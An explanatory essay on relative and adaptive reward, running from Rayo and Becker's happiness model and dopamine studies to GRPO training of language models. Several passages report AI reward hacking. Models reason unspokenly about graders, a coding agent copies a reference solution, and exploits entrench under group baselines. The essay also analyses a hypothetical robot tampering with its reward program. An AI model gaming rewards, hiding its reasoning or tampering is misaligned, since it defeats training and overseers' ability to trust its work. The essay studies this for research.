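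These findings weaken the view that reward leaves no trace in what a model pursues, but they do not show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Researchers also cannot rely on models to mention the grader in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

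## Relative reward: outcomes judged against a reference point

Tampering is attractive to an agent if a high signal stays as rewarding as it was at first, but animal pleasure usually fades. A person who gets a pay rise enjoys it for a while, then gets used to the new salary, and may resent it after learning that a colleague earns more. Both reactions are examples of relative reward. The person judges the salary against a reference point, which is their own past pay in the first case and a colleague's pay in the second.

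*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), by the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker, derives both kinds of comparison from the limits of the brain. A 2005 draft contains the full argument. Rayo and Becker treat happiness as a measuring instrument that an individual uses to rank options. An instrument with limited range and precision, such as a voltmeter, works best when it is set to the problem at hand.

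### Where to put a limited signal

Rayo and Becker imagine a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She sees her surroundings, chooses a route, and comes home with an amount of fruit y, which is the average amount for that route plus luck. Her happiness V(y) depends on the fruit and not on the route, because she knows her surroundings and a route for every situation cannot evolve in advance. She picks the route with the highest expected happiness.

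Her happiness has two limits. It must lie between 0 and 1, because a finite brain cannot produce unlimited pleasure. She also cannot rank two options whose expected happiness differs by no more than a small amount ε, so she picks between them at random. With perfect precision, any happiness function that rises with fruit would lead her to the best option, and with an unlimited range, the function could be steep enough for her to notice every difference. Because she has both limits, the function can be steep only in some places.

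Suppose the best option brings 10 fruits on average and another brings 9. The number of fruits varies normally around each average with a standard deviation of 2, and she cannot detect differences in expected happiness smaller than ε = 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, the two options give an expected happiness of 0.10 and 0.09, so she cannot tell them apart. She would settle for any option that averages more than about 5 fruits. Now suppose happiness is 0 below 10 fruits and 1 from 10 upwards. The best option then makes her happy with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.31. She easily notices this difference of 0.19, and can even detect a drop of about a quarter of a fruit in the average.

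No other function does better than such a step. Take the best option and the worst option that she still confuses with it. The difference in expected happiness between them is

∫ V(y) [f₁(y) − f₂(y)] dy

where f₁(y) and f₂(y) are the probability densities of bringing home y fruits under the best option and the worse one. To make the integral as large as possible, V must be 1 wherever f₁ is larger and 0 wherever f₂ is larger. Rayo and Becker assume that luck has a single peak, so the two curves cross only once, between their averages, and V jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. As ε shrinks, the two options move closer together and the jump moves to the average output of the best choice. That average is the reference point.

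An earlier version, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004), derives the same function by treating happiness as a reward for effort. A jump in happiness at the expected output gives the individual the strongest reason to work a little harder, just as a bonus for meeting a target works best when the target is within reach.

Real feelings come in degrees, and the step depends on simplifying assumptions. If extreme happiness or misery harms the body, the best function becomes a smooth S-shaped curve, steepest around the reference point. The slope should also spread over a wider range of outcomes if the forager knows something about the day's prospects that her built-in standard cannot take into account.

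If good and bad luck are equally likely, a forager who always makes the best choice is happy only half of the time. Her choices match the standard, so whether her outcome exceeds it depends only on luck. She cannot become permanently happy by choosing well. In the model, this is a side effect of accurate measurement, not a defence against tampering.

### Habits and neighbours

A fixed reference point stops working when conditions change. Suppose fruit becomes more plentiful and the best option now averages 14, while the step stays at 10. The best option makes the forager happy 98% of the time, and an option averaging 13 does so 93% of the time. The difference of about 0.044 is too small for her to notice, so she no longer chooses well. Moving the step to 14 restores the difference of 0.19.

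The right new position depends on how conditions change. In Rayo and Becker's simplest case they drift: today's conditions are yesterday's plus a new random shock. If the forager made the best choice yesterday, then yesterday's output is the best available forecast for today, and the reference point is

ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁

She has formed a habit, since she is happy only if she does at least as well as before. When earlier days also help predict today's conditions, the reference point becomes a weighted combination of past outputs, and the weights show how slowly she gets used to a change.

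When a shock affects everyone, the reference point should be the neighbours' average, ȳₜ. In a drought, yesterday's harvest is a poor guide to what anyone could have found today, but ȳₜ shows it directly. A firm does the same when it pays salespeople for outselling their colleagues, because a weak market affects all of them and cancels out of the comparison.

If personal conditions drift and shared shocks also occur, the best reference point combines the two:

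ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + (ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁)

The forager is happy if her output has changed at least as favourably as her neighbours' average. Economists call this a difference in differences. The table applies each rule to the same four days, although each rule is best only under its own conditions.

| Day | Her fruit | Neighbours' average | Judged by her own past | Judged by neighbours | Judged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
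| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | happy (10) | unhappy (15) | unhappy (15) |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | happy (12) | unhappy (15) | happy (12) |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | unhappy (13) | unhappy (12) | happy (10) |

The numbers in brackets are the reference points. On day 2 the forager's harvest rises by 2 fruits while her neighbours' rises by 5, so under the combined rule she is disappointed despite the improvement. On day 3 she is still behind them, but the gap is no longer growing. On day 4 her harvest falls by 2 and theirs by 3, so she is happy despite the smaller harvest.

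The combined rule implies that people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own. A neighbour who has always been richer should bother them less than one who has just become richer. Rayo and Becker consider this their most distinctive result, because the usual formulas for peer comparison include only what others have now.

Larry Samuelson's *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (2004) offers a different explanation, in which concern for what others consume compensates for incomplete information about the environment. A newcomer who does not know how much food to save for the winter can learn from how much the neighbours eat. Wanting to keep up with them leads the newcomer to copy a choice that may reflect better knowledge. In Rayo and Becker's model, by contrast, the neighbours' results help evaluate a choice the forager has already made. The two explanations are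 compatible, and observing envy is not enough to tell which is right.

### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people report more happiness than poorer people in the same country, yet average happiness did not seem to rise as countries grew richer. Relative reward would explain this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox. If people judge their income entirely against the incomes around them, a rise that everyone shares does not make them happier.

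Rayo and Becker use this to support the difference in differences. Suppose the reference point puts a weight of 1 on the neighbours' present income, as the strongest version of Easterlin's claim requires, and a weight of 0.5 on a person's own past income, because people get used to what they earn. These weights add up to 1.5, so a general and permanent rise in income would eventually raise the reference point by more than income rose and make everyone less happy. A weight of −0.5 on the neighbours' past income brings the total back to 1.

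The main empirical challenge came from the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers in 2008. They compared surveys from many more countries and found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives. The relationship was about as strong between countries as between individuals within a country, and they found no income level at which it stopped. Satisfaction also tended to rise with economic growth, although the United States was an exception. Easterlin and his co-authors replied that happiness and income move together over short periods, such as a recession and recovery, but not over the long term.

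If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, reference points only partly adjust to general prosperity. That would be evidence against a weight of 1 on other people's income, but not against peer comparison itself. The surveys also test the theory only indirectly, because how people judge their lives as a whole may not reflect the hedonic signal that guides their daily choices.

### Why people fail to foresee the adjustment

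People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, yet Californians are no happier than other Americans. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that such mistakes can increase fitness. They distinguish decision utility, the happiness a person anticipates when choosing, from experienced utility, the happiness that follows.

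Their model extends Rayo and Becker's to a life with two periods. Suppose the best choices bring an average of 10 units of fitness in each period. Before the first choice, the best place for the step is the expected total of 20. Once the first period's result is known, the step is more useful at that result plus 10, where it helps the individual make the second choice. Suppose the first period brings 13 and the second 9. The total of 22 would have looked good before the first choice, when the reference point was 20, but the reference point has since moved to 23, so the individual is unhappy.

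An individual who foresaw this shift in the reference point would make worse choices. Suppose they pick a number x between 0 and 1, which adds x units of fitness now and subtracts x² units later. The best choice is x = 0.5, for a net gain of 0.25. But someone who chose by correctly predicting their later happiness would realise that any gain now will raise the later reference point. Only the later loss would then matter, so they would choose x = 0 and gain nothing. In another of Robson and Samuelson's cases, expected later happiness is ½ whatever the individual does first, so it gives them no incentive to choose one first action over another.

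### Failing now to be happier later

Someone who understands how the reference point moves could also lower it on purpose. Rayo and Becker examine this possibility for a forager who cares about future happiness, with a discount factor δ. Her reference point follows a fixed formula, which gives weight α₁ to yesterday's output, α₂ to the output of the day before, and so on. If she collects slightly less fruit today, she loses some happiness today, but her reference point will be lower by a fraction α₁ of the shortfall tomorrow and α₂ the day after. A small shortfall therefore pays if and only if

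δα₁ + δ²α₂ + δ³α₃ + … > 1

If only yesterday counts, with a weight of 1, and δ is 0.9, the sum is 0.9 and the forager has no reason to hold back. With weights of 0.8 and 0.7 on the last two days, the sum is 0.72 + 0.57 = 1.29, so she has a reason to hold back. The sum cannot exceed 1 if δ is below 1 and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 or less. Larger weights suit a situation in which success leads to more success, so that a good season predicts an even better one.

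The condition covers only small shortfalls, and a large one can increase the forager's total happiness even when the sum is below 1. Let the weights be 0.5 and 0.5, with δ = 0.9, so the sum is 0.855. As before, the best choice averages 10 fruits and luck has a standard deviation of 2. If she brings home 1 fruit fewer, she loses 0.19 of expected happiness today and gains 0.17 over the next two days after discounting, so she is slightly worse off. If she brings home nothing, she loses 0.50 today and gains 0.84. Happiness cannot fall below 0, so she loses little more happiness by failing completely than by failing narrowly, but she lowers her reference point much further. If she idled every third day, she would be happy about two days in three instead of one in two.

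Rayo and Becker's remedy is to base the reference point on what the forager could have achieved instead of what she did achieve. Suppose she stays at home on a day when the best choice would have brought 12 fruits. A reference point based on her output would drop, but one based on the conditions would still count the day as 12 fruits, so idling would make her less happy today and no happier tomorrow. But this works only if the forager knows how much of a poor harvest was her own doing and cannot persuade herself that she was unlucky.

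Ignorance also gives some protection. Rayo and Becker cite findings that people underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances, and someone who does not expect their standards to fall has no reason to lower them deliberately. An artificial agent that plans with an accurate model of its own reward would lack this protection.

With peer comparison, the forager may also be able to manipulate her reward by choosing her neighbours. She would gain from spoiling their harvest too, but she cannot easily change what they collect. Suppose she always collects 12 fruits and moves from a group that averages 15 to one that averages 9. If she judges herself only by her neighbours, she will usually be happy from then on. Under the combined rule, her reference point falls to 12 + 9 − 15 = 6 on the day she moves and returns to 12 the next day, so the gain lasts one day. Rayo and Becker take the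 reference group as given, and they knew of no satisfactory model of how people form one.

### Relative reward for a machine

A designer could give the can-collecting robot a reward with the same structure. Each day it earns one point per can, minus the average number of cans it collected per day over the previous five days. One more can today adds a point today and takes 0.2 points off each of the next five days. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the later losses add up to 0.97, so the extra can is worth only 0.03 points overall. The robot still gains by working, but so little that a modest penalty for moving around would outweigh the gain. Robson and Samuelson found a similar result for people who foresee their own adjustment.

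The problem disappears if the robot cares only about today's reward, because it then treats its past average as fixed. It also disappears if the designer measures what the robot could have collected, for instance by counting the cans left at the end of the day. But that count becomes part of the reward process, and the robot can tamper with it by hiding cans.

Machine learning more often uses a reference point as a baseline, a number the designer subtracts from the reward only when calculating how to update the agent. The reward itself stays the same, and so does the best policy if the baseline does not depend on the action. Suppose the robot can search the kitchen for an expected reward of 8 or the corridor for 5. Subtracting 6 from both leaves 2 and −1, so the kitchen is still better by 3.

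The same holds for an agent that learns by adjusting probabilities. A policy-gradient method shifts the agent's parameters in the direction that makes an action more likely, in proportion to the reward for that action. If π(a) is the probability of action a, subtracting a baseline b changes the average update by

−b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b Σ ∇π(a) = −b ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so any increases are matched by equal decreases, and the effects of the baseline cancel out. A well-chosen baseline speeds up learning by making individual updates less noisy, without changing their average direction.

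This kind of baseline gives the agent no reason to underperform, because lowering it does not increase the reward that training maximises. For the same reason, it offers no protection against tampering. If the robot can earn 100 points by editing its reward program, subtracting a baseline of 6 leaves 94 for tampering and 2 for searching the kitchen.

### Comparing answers within a group

A common way to train language models on mathematics and code uses a baseline that closely resembles Rayo and Becker's peer comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. As *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out, the advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

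Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In practice, a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. The difficulty of the question plays the part of the drought: it affects every answer in the group, and subtracting the average removes it.

The average includes the answer's own reward, so this baseline depends slightly on the action. In a group of eight, however, rᵢ − r̄ is 7/8 of the difference between rᵢ and the average of the other seven, so including the answer's own reward changes only the size of the update. Dividing by σ has a larger effect, because it gives some questions more influence on training than others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division.

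Suppose that one of eight answers finds an exploit and scores 1, while the others are honest attempts that fail and score 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65. Each of the other answers has an advantage of −0.38. As training makes the exploit more common, the numbers change:

| Answers that use the exploit | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failed honest answer |
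|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

(Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which turns 2.65 into 2.47.)

Once all eight answers use the exploit, its advantage is zero and it has become normal, much as a higher salary does. The model keeps using it, because nothing pushes the model back towards honest work. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes one exception: many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and this penalty still applies when every advantage is zero. Rayo and Becker's neighbours make their own choices, whereas the eight answers come from a single model and can all start using the same exploit together.

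Dividing by σ limits the advantage a single exploit can have, so a lone exploit that scores a million also has an advantage of 2.65. But it can still shrink the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. Suppose four answers are right and score 1, three are wrong and score 0, and the eighth exploits a bug and scores 100. The average is now 13. The right answers have an advantage of −0.36 and the wrong ones −0.40, so training discourages both almost equally. Had the eighth answer scored 0, the right answers would have had an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1.

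### Reward hacking under group comparison

In experiments from 2026, models trained with GRPO hacked their rewards. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that one coding agent searched a software project's history for the reference solution instead of writing its own. Other researchers have studied when such behaviour becomes established.

Difficult questions should encourage exploits, because a rare success has a large advantage. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model rarely produced such answers on its own, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data.

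Twelve pairs of experiments differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted worthless answers about equally often in both sets, but each one they accepted carried about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

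In all 12 main runs with an exploit, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest "exposure", which is how often the model produced it at the start multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Once most answers in each group used that exploit, the average reward, which serves as the reference point, rose to match the exploit's success rate. After that, only answers that the judge accepted more often could still become more common. In several runs, the higher reference point moved the model to a more reliable exploit. Honest answers could not compete because the model seldom solved these problems.

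*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) measured how far performance can fall while reward rises. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An automatic check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made hacking easy because the model's earlier training had included examples of it.

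Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably detect such errors from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, answers and check results, and it looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Every group average comes from this record, so a better baseline cannot solve the problem, but outside information can. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers to new prompts were correct. Rayo and Becker's remedy also requires knowing what the forager could have achieved, which output alone does not show.

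A second evaluator can also help. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to an answer when its training score is much higher than the second evaluator's score. It applies this weight before calculating the group's reference point, so a suspicious score has less influence on how training treats the other answers. In a test on medical questions, an independent judge's average score rose from 0.271 with ordinary GRPO to 0.317. The gap between the training score and the judge's score shrank from 0.294 to 0.232, so most of it remained. The method cannot detect an exploit that raises the training score and the second evaluator's score equally.

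## Adaptive reward: a scale that follows the range of outcomes

GRPO subtracts an average from each reward and divides the result by the spread. The subtraction moves the reference point, which changes how much an agent must achieve before its reward is positive. The division changes the scale, so the same improvement counts for more or less. Reward is adaptive if its scale readjusts to the range of outcomes an agent currently encounters.

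The two operations can affect behaviour differently. Suppose the can-collecting robot can work for ten minutes at 3 points a minute, or clear an easy corner of the office for two minutes at 5 points a minute and then switch itself off. The plans earn 30 and 10 points. Dividing every reward by 10 leaves 3 and 1, so the robot still prefers to keep working. Subtracting 4 points from every minute's reward leaves −10 and 2, and the robot now prefers to stop early. (A baseline avoids this problem because it enters only the calculation of updates.)

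A fixed change of scale makes no difference to an agent with perfect precision, but it matters when a signal has only a few levels. In the simplest case, Rayo and Becker's forager has two levels of happiness, so the only question is where to put the jump between them. With ten levels, their spacing matters too.

### Where to put the thresholds

*Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) models an individual who repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two bushes with different amounts of fruit. Both amounts come from the same probability distribution. N thresholds divide the range of possible amounts into N + 1 intervals, and the individual perceives only which interval each amount falls into. The reward signal for each option is the number of thresholds that its amount exceeds.

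If the two amounts fall into different intervals, the individual picks the larger one. If they fall into the same interval, the individual picks at random and is wrong half of the time. Let pₙ be the probability that an amount falls into interval n. The probability of an error is then

½ (p₀² + p₁² + … + p_N²)

This sum is smallest when all the intervals are equally likely, so that each pₙ is 1/(N + 1). The error rate is then

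(N + 1) × ½ × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1))

The best place for a single threshold is the median, where the error rate is 25%. With nine thresholds, the best places are the deciles, the points that divide the outcomes into ten equally common groups, and the error rate falls to 5%.

The best positions for the thresholds therefore depend on which outcomes are common. Suppose the bushes hold between 0 and 10 fruits, with every amount equally likely, and the thresholds are at 1, 2, 3, ..., 9. The season then improves, so that most bushes hold 8 fruits or more and the probability of finding fewer than y fruits becomes (y/10)⁵. The old thresholds now lead to more errors, in 13.7% of choices, because about two-thirds of the bushes fall into the top two intervals. If every bush holds more than 9 fruits, all of them exceed the top threshold, and the individual is wrong half of the time.

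With many well-placed thresholds, the signal for an outcome is its percentile rank. For example, an outcome better than 70% of the others gets a signal of 0.7. The average rank is 0.5 in any distribution, so a lasting improvement raises the average signal only until the thresholds adjust.

Counting errors treats all mistakes alike, but confusing 1 fruit with 5 loses more fruit than confusing 8 with 9. To get the most fruit, the individual should place somewhat more thresholds where outcomes are rare than it would to minimize errors, because the intervals there are wide and the mistakes are large. In 2009 the economist Nick Netzer worked out that the best density of thresholds is proportional to f to the power 2/3, where f is the probability density of the outcomes. The average signal then depends on the shape of the distribution, but doubling every outcome still has no lasting effect on that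 average.

### A rule that moves the thresholds

An individual who enters a new environment does not know its deciles. Robson and colleagues show that a simple rule can find them. Whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, both move one small step towards each other. An outcome above the top threshold moves it up, and an outcome below the bottom threshold moves it down.

Each threshold therefore moves up when an outcome lands in the interval just above it and down when one lands in the interval just below. It stops drifting when outcomes are equally likely to land in either. If this is true of every threshold, all the intervals are equally likely, which gives the fewest errors. Robson and colleagues prove that the thresholds settle ever closer to these positions as the steps get smaller, whatever the distribution. The rule uses only the interval in which each outcome falls. With two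 thresholds, it is the only rule of this simple kind that works in the long run.

In one simulation, nine thresholds started at the deciles of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. After 20,000 outcomes, the distribution shifted upwards in the same way as in the fruit example. Once the thresholds had adjusted, an outcome of 0.5 was at the bottom of the scale instead of the middle. The shift would have raised the average signal from 0.5 to about 0.87 at first, but the average then returned to 0.5.

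Adaptation takes longest after very large changes. Suppose the amounts of fruit jump from between 0 and 10 to between 20 and 30. Each outcome raises the top threshold by 0.1, so it takes 110 outcomes to move from 9 to 20. Until then, every choice is random. The other thresholds start to move only after the top one has entered the new range.

Larger steps would make the thresholds adapt faster, but the thresholds would then jump around more once they had adapted. The best step size therefore depends on how often conditions change. Robson and colleagues suggest that this is why people take years to get used to a new place but adjust much faster to the stakes in a poker game. They assume that natural selection produces rules that perform well, and do not model how such a rule might have evolved. They show that a good rule can be simple, but whether brains use it remains an open question.

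### Why rising outcomes feel better

The thresholds lag behind a steady trend. Suppose outcomes rise by a fraction α of a step each time. To keep up, each threshold must also rise by that fraction on average. It moves up with the probability of the interval above it and down with the probability of the interval below, so the trend is sustainable only if

probability of the interval above = probability of the interval below + α

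With one threshold and α = 0.2, rising outcomes must exceed the threshold 60% of the time, compared with 50% when there is no trend and 40% when outcomes fall at the same rate. For as long as a trend lasts, the individual gets more good news than bad if things are improving, and the reverse if they are getting worse.

In a simulation with three thresholds, Robson and colleagues let outcomes rise for 50,000 periods, jump to a much higher level, and then decline at the same rate as they had risen. Outcomes were better on average in the second half, but the average signal was lower, apart from a spike just after the jump.

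This could help explain why many employers raise wages with length of service. The usual explanation is that a firm first invests in training and then pays more to keep the trained worker. Robson and Robalino cite 1993 research by the economists Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens on two jobs that fit this explanation badly. Airline pilots often arrive already trained by the military, and intercity bus drivers have little room to improve, yet the pay of both rises with tenure. A 1942 experiment found a similar effect in rats. Rats trained on small rewards ran faster towards a large reward than rats that had received large rewards all along.

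The wage explanation assumes that workers foresee how their scale will move and choose the job with the highest average signal. Robson and Samuelson's account of people who overestimate the pleasures of California assumes that those people don't foresee how their scale will move. Each assumption could hold for different decisions, but neither model includes a rule for when it applies.

The thresholds also can't keep up with a trend that rises too fast. With N thresholds, α must be below 2/(N(N + 1)), which is about 0.022 for nine thresholds. Just below that limit, the average signal is 0.70. If outcomes rise faster, the lowest thresholds fall permanently behind. If outcomes rise by more than a full step each time, all the thresholds fall behind, because none can move more than one step per outcome. The signal then stays at its maximum, and the individual can no longer tell better options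 from worse ones.

### What dopamine neurons do

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical messenger dopamine. They fire more when a reward is larger than expected and less when it is smaller, so their activity resembles a prediction error. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) examined whether these responses also adjust to the range of possible rewards.

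A monkey saw one of three pictures, each followed two seconds later by a 50% chance of juice. The amount was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml, depending on the picture. When juice arrived, it exceeded the expected amount by 0.025 ml after the first picture and by 0.25 ml after the third, yet the 57 neurons responded about equally in all three cases. If they had only subtracted the expected amount, their response after the third picture should have been much larger. The neurons could distinguish the amounts, since 43 of 55 responded more strongly to the largest than to the smallest when the juice came without a picture.

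Evidence that the reference point moves came from a second monkey. The same 0.15 ml of juice raised the activity of its neurons when the alternative was 0.05 ml and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5 ml. The effect was clear across the group of 53 neurons, but statistically significant in only 19 individually.

The experiment supports an adaptive scale, but not the gradual adjustment rule. The pictures alternated unpredictably, so the neurons must have switched between scales within seconds, using what the monkeys had already learned about each picture. The brain also kept information about the absolute amounts, because when a picture first appeared, the neurons responded more strongly if it predicted more juice on average.

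Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, did not find the same adjustment. They first let two monkeys choose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice, and used the choices to work out how much the monkeys valued each amount from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. The resulting curve was S-shaped and rose most steeply in the middle, where an extra drop was worth most to the monkeys.

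The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The two outcomes were always 0.3 ml apart, so the better one always exceeded the average by 0.15 ml. The neurons' response followed the slope of the monkeys' value curve and was about twice as strong in the middle gamble, with an effect size of 1.4 against 0.7 and 0.6 in the others. Neurons that rescaled to each gamble would have responded equally to all three.

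The threshold model predicts an S-shaped curve when middling outcomes are the most common. But when Stauffer and colleagues measured the curve again with only 0 to 0.5 ml of juice, they found only the lower part of the original S, not a new S fitted to the smaller range. They suggest that the neurons did not adapt to each gamble because the rewards in this experiment covered a larger range and varied in a more demanding way than those in Tobler and colleagues' experiment.

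Partial adjustment may be more typical. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range*, found that neurons representing the value of juice in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, adapted only partly. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (2017) reports that people's brain responses were more sensitive to prediction errors when rewards varied less. The effect appeared in participants given a placebo, but not when the researchers analysed all the groups together.

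### Wrong choices in a new context

Adaptation causes mistakes when an individual compares options whose values it learned on different scales. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with 60 people who chose between pairs of abstract symbols for money. In one pair, the better symbol had a 75% chance of paying €1 and the worse one had a 25% chance. Another pair had the same probabilities but paid only 10 cents. Two other pairs involved losses instead of gains.

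After learning the pairs, participants chose between symbols from different pairs. The worse symbol in the €1 pair was worth 25 cents on average, and the better symbol in the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents. Yet participants chose the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the choices in which it appeared, and the €1 symbol in 41%. Direct comparisons between symbols showed the same kind of reversal.

Bavard and colleagues explain the results with a mixture of absolute and relative reward:

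R = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × absolute reward

On the relative scale, a win counts as 1 in both pairs, so the better 10-cent symbol is worth 0.75 and the worse €1 symbol 0.25. In euros, they are worth 0.075 and 0.25. The researchers estimated an average weight of ω = 0.5, which gives mixed values of 0.41 and 0.25, so the 10-cent symbol is valued more highly even though it pays less on average. Any weight above about 0.26 produces the same mistake.

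Participants who gave more weight (ω) to relative value were better at learning the 10-cent pairs, where an absolute signal would have been weak, but they later did worse when comparing symbols across pairs. The weight was higher in participants who had also seen what the rejected symbol would have paid, and in those who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs.

Researchers disagree about the exact mechanism. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* contrasts rescaling by the range with the dominant view, divisive normalisation, which comes from research on perception. Earlier experiments could not separate the two because they often predict the same choices. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) proposes that people add an internal reward of their own to the one they receive. In one data set,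 that model best described an estimated 50% of participants, and range adaptation 39%. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) examines a simpler influence, people's tendency to repeat choices they have often made. Since participants pick the better symbol of each pair many times while learning, repetition could explain some of their later mistakes.

Rats show the bias too. In a study reported by Bordeaux Neurocampus, Lachlan Ferguson, Magdalena Soukupova and colleagues found that both people and rats judge rewards relative to their context and make systematic errors as a result.

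### Simulated agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey and colleagues built expectations and aspirations into the reward of simulated agents. Their formula has three weights, each between 0 and 1:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The second term shrinks as the agent gets used to a reward, and the third is negative whenever the reward is below the aspiration level. Both terms work by subtraction, and nothing in the formula divides by the spread, so the simulations test a changing reference point rather than a changing scale.

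Most of the agents lived on a 7 × 7 grid with walls, one food square worth 1 point, some poison worth −1, and some squares that were hard to leave. The researchers searched for the best weights and aspiration level in each environment and compared the task points agents collected over a lifetime.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
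|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made agents explore. An agent with an aspiration of 0.9 that enters an empty square receives −0.9 before weighting, so it lowers that square's value. Unvisited squares still have a value of 0, so they now look better. An agent that learns only from the task reward receives 0 everywhere until it finds food by chance.

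Expectations helped when the food moved. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point per step at the food comes to value that square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent takes a long time to unlearn such a high value after the food disappears. In a small test with an aspiration of 0.95, the square's value rose only to 5 with comparison alone, and to 1.04 when Dubey and colleagues added expectations. These agents gave up on the empty square much sooner.

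The same features made the agents less happy, if happiness means the value of f. The agents that collected the most task points were usually moderately dissatisfied. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would be content almost anywhere, because even an empty square gives it 0.1. It would probably never find the food. If the aspiration was too high, every square looked bad and the agent learned a poor route.

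On a larger grid, some agents with an aspiration came to avoid food. Eating sent them back to the starting area, which they had visited so often without reward that its value had become very low, so they took detours around the food to delay the return. Adding expectations solved this, because an agent that expects a bad result gets a positive signal when the result is neutral. In this setting, comparison alone earned 132 points and the best combination of all three terms earned 153.

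Aspirations also gave no benefit when the options were too similar. In a task with ten options whose average rewards were all close to 1, agents with a fixed aspiration earned 4,786 points and agents without one earned 4,792. The aspiration only made the agents less satisfied. When the ten options differed more, a fixed aspiration raised earnings from 4,384 to 4,649, and an aspiration that rose over time raised them to 4,796. But agents using a standard exploration method that tracks uncertainty earned 4,876. Much of the advantage therefore comes from compensating for weak exploration, and better-designed agents would need aspirations less.

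### A false reward on an adaptive scale

Neither Robson and colleagues nor Dubey and colleagues studied agents that could tamper with their reward, but their formulas show what would happen. Suppose the can-collecting robot changes its program so that every score is 100 points higher. On the threshold scale, all the scores then exceed the top threshold, so the signal goes to its maximum. The thresholds climb until they have also risen by 100, and the signal returns to its old average.

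The robot still has a reason not to undo the change. If it removed the extra 100 points after the thresholds had risen, every score would fall below the lowest threshold, and the signal would stay at its minimum until the thresholds came back down. Drug tolerance gives a user a similar reason not to quit.

A reward signal can also fade without losing its influence on choice. Suppose a robot uses Dubey and colleagues' formula with the expectation term alone, w₂ = 1, and a discount factor of 0.99. If it receives r at every step, it learns a value of Q = r/1.01. If it tampers for 100 points a step, its reward starts at 100 and falls to about 1 as its expectation rises. But the learned value of tampering is 99, still 100 times the 0.99 for honest work at 1 point a step, so the robot continues to prefer tampering even though each further act brings little reward.

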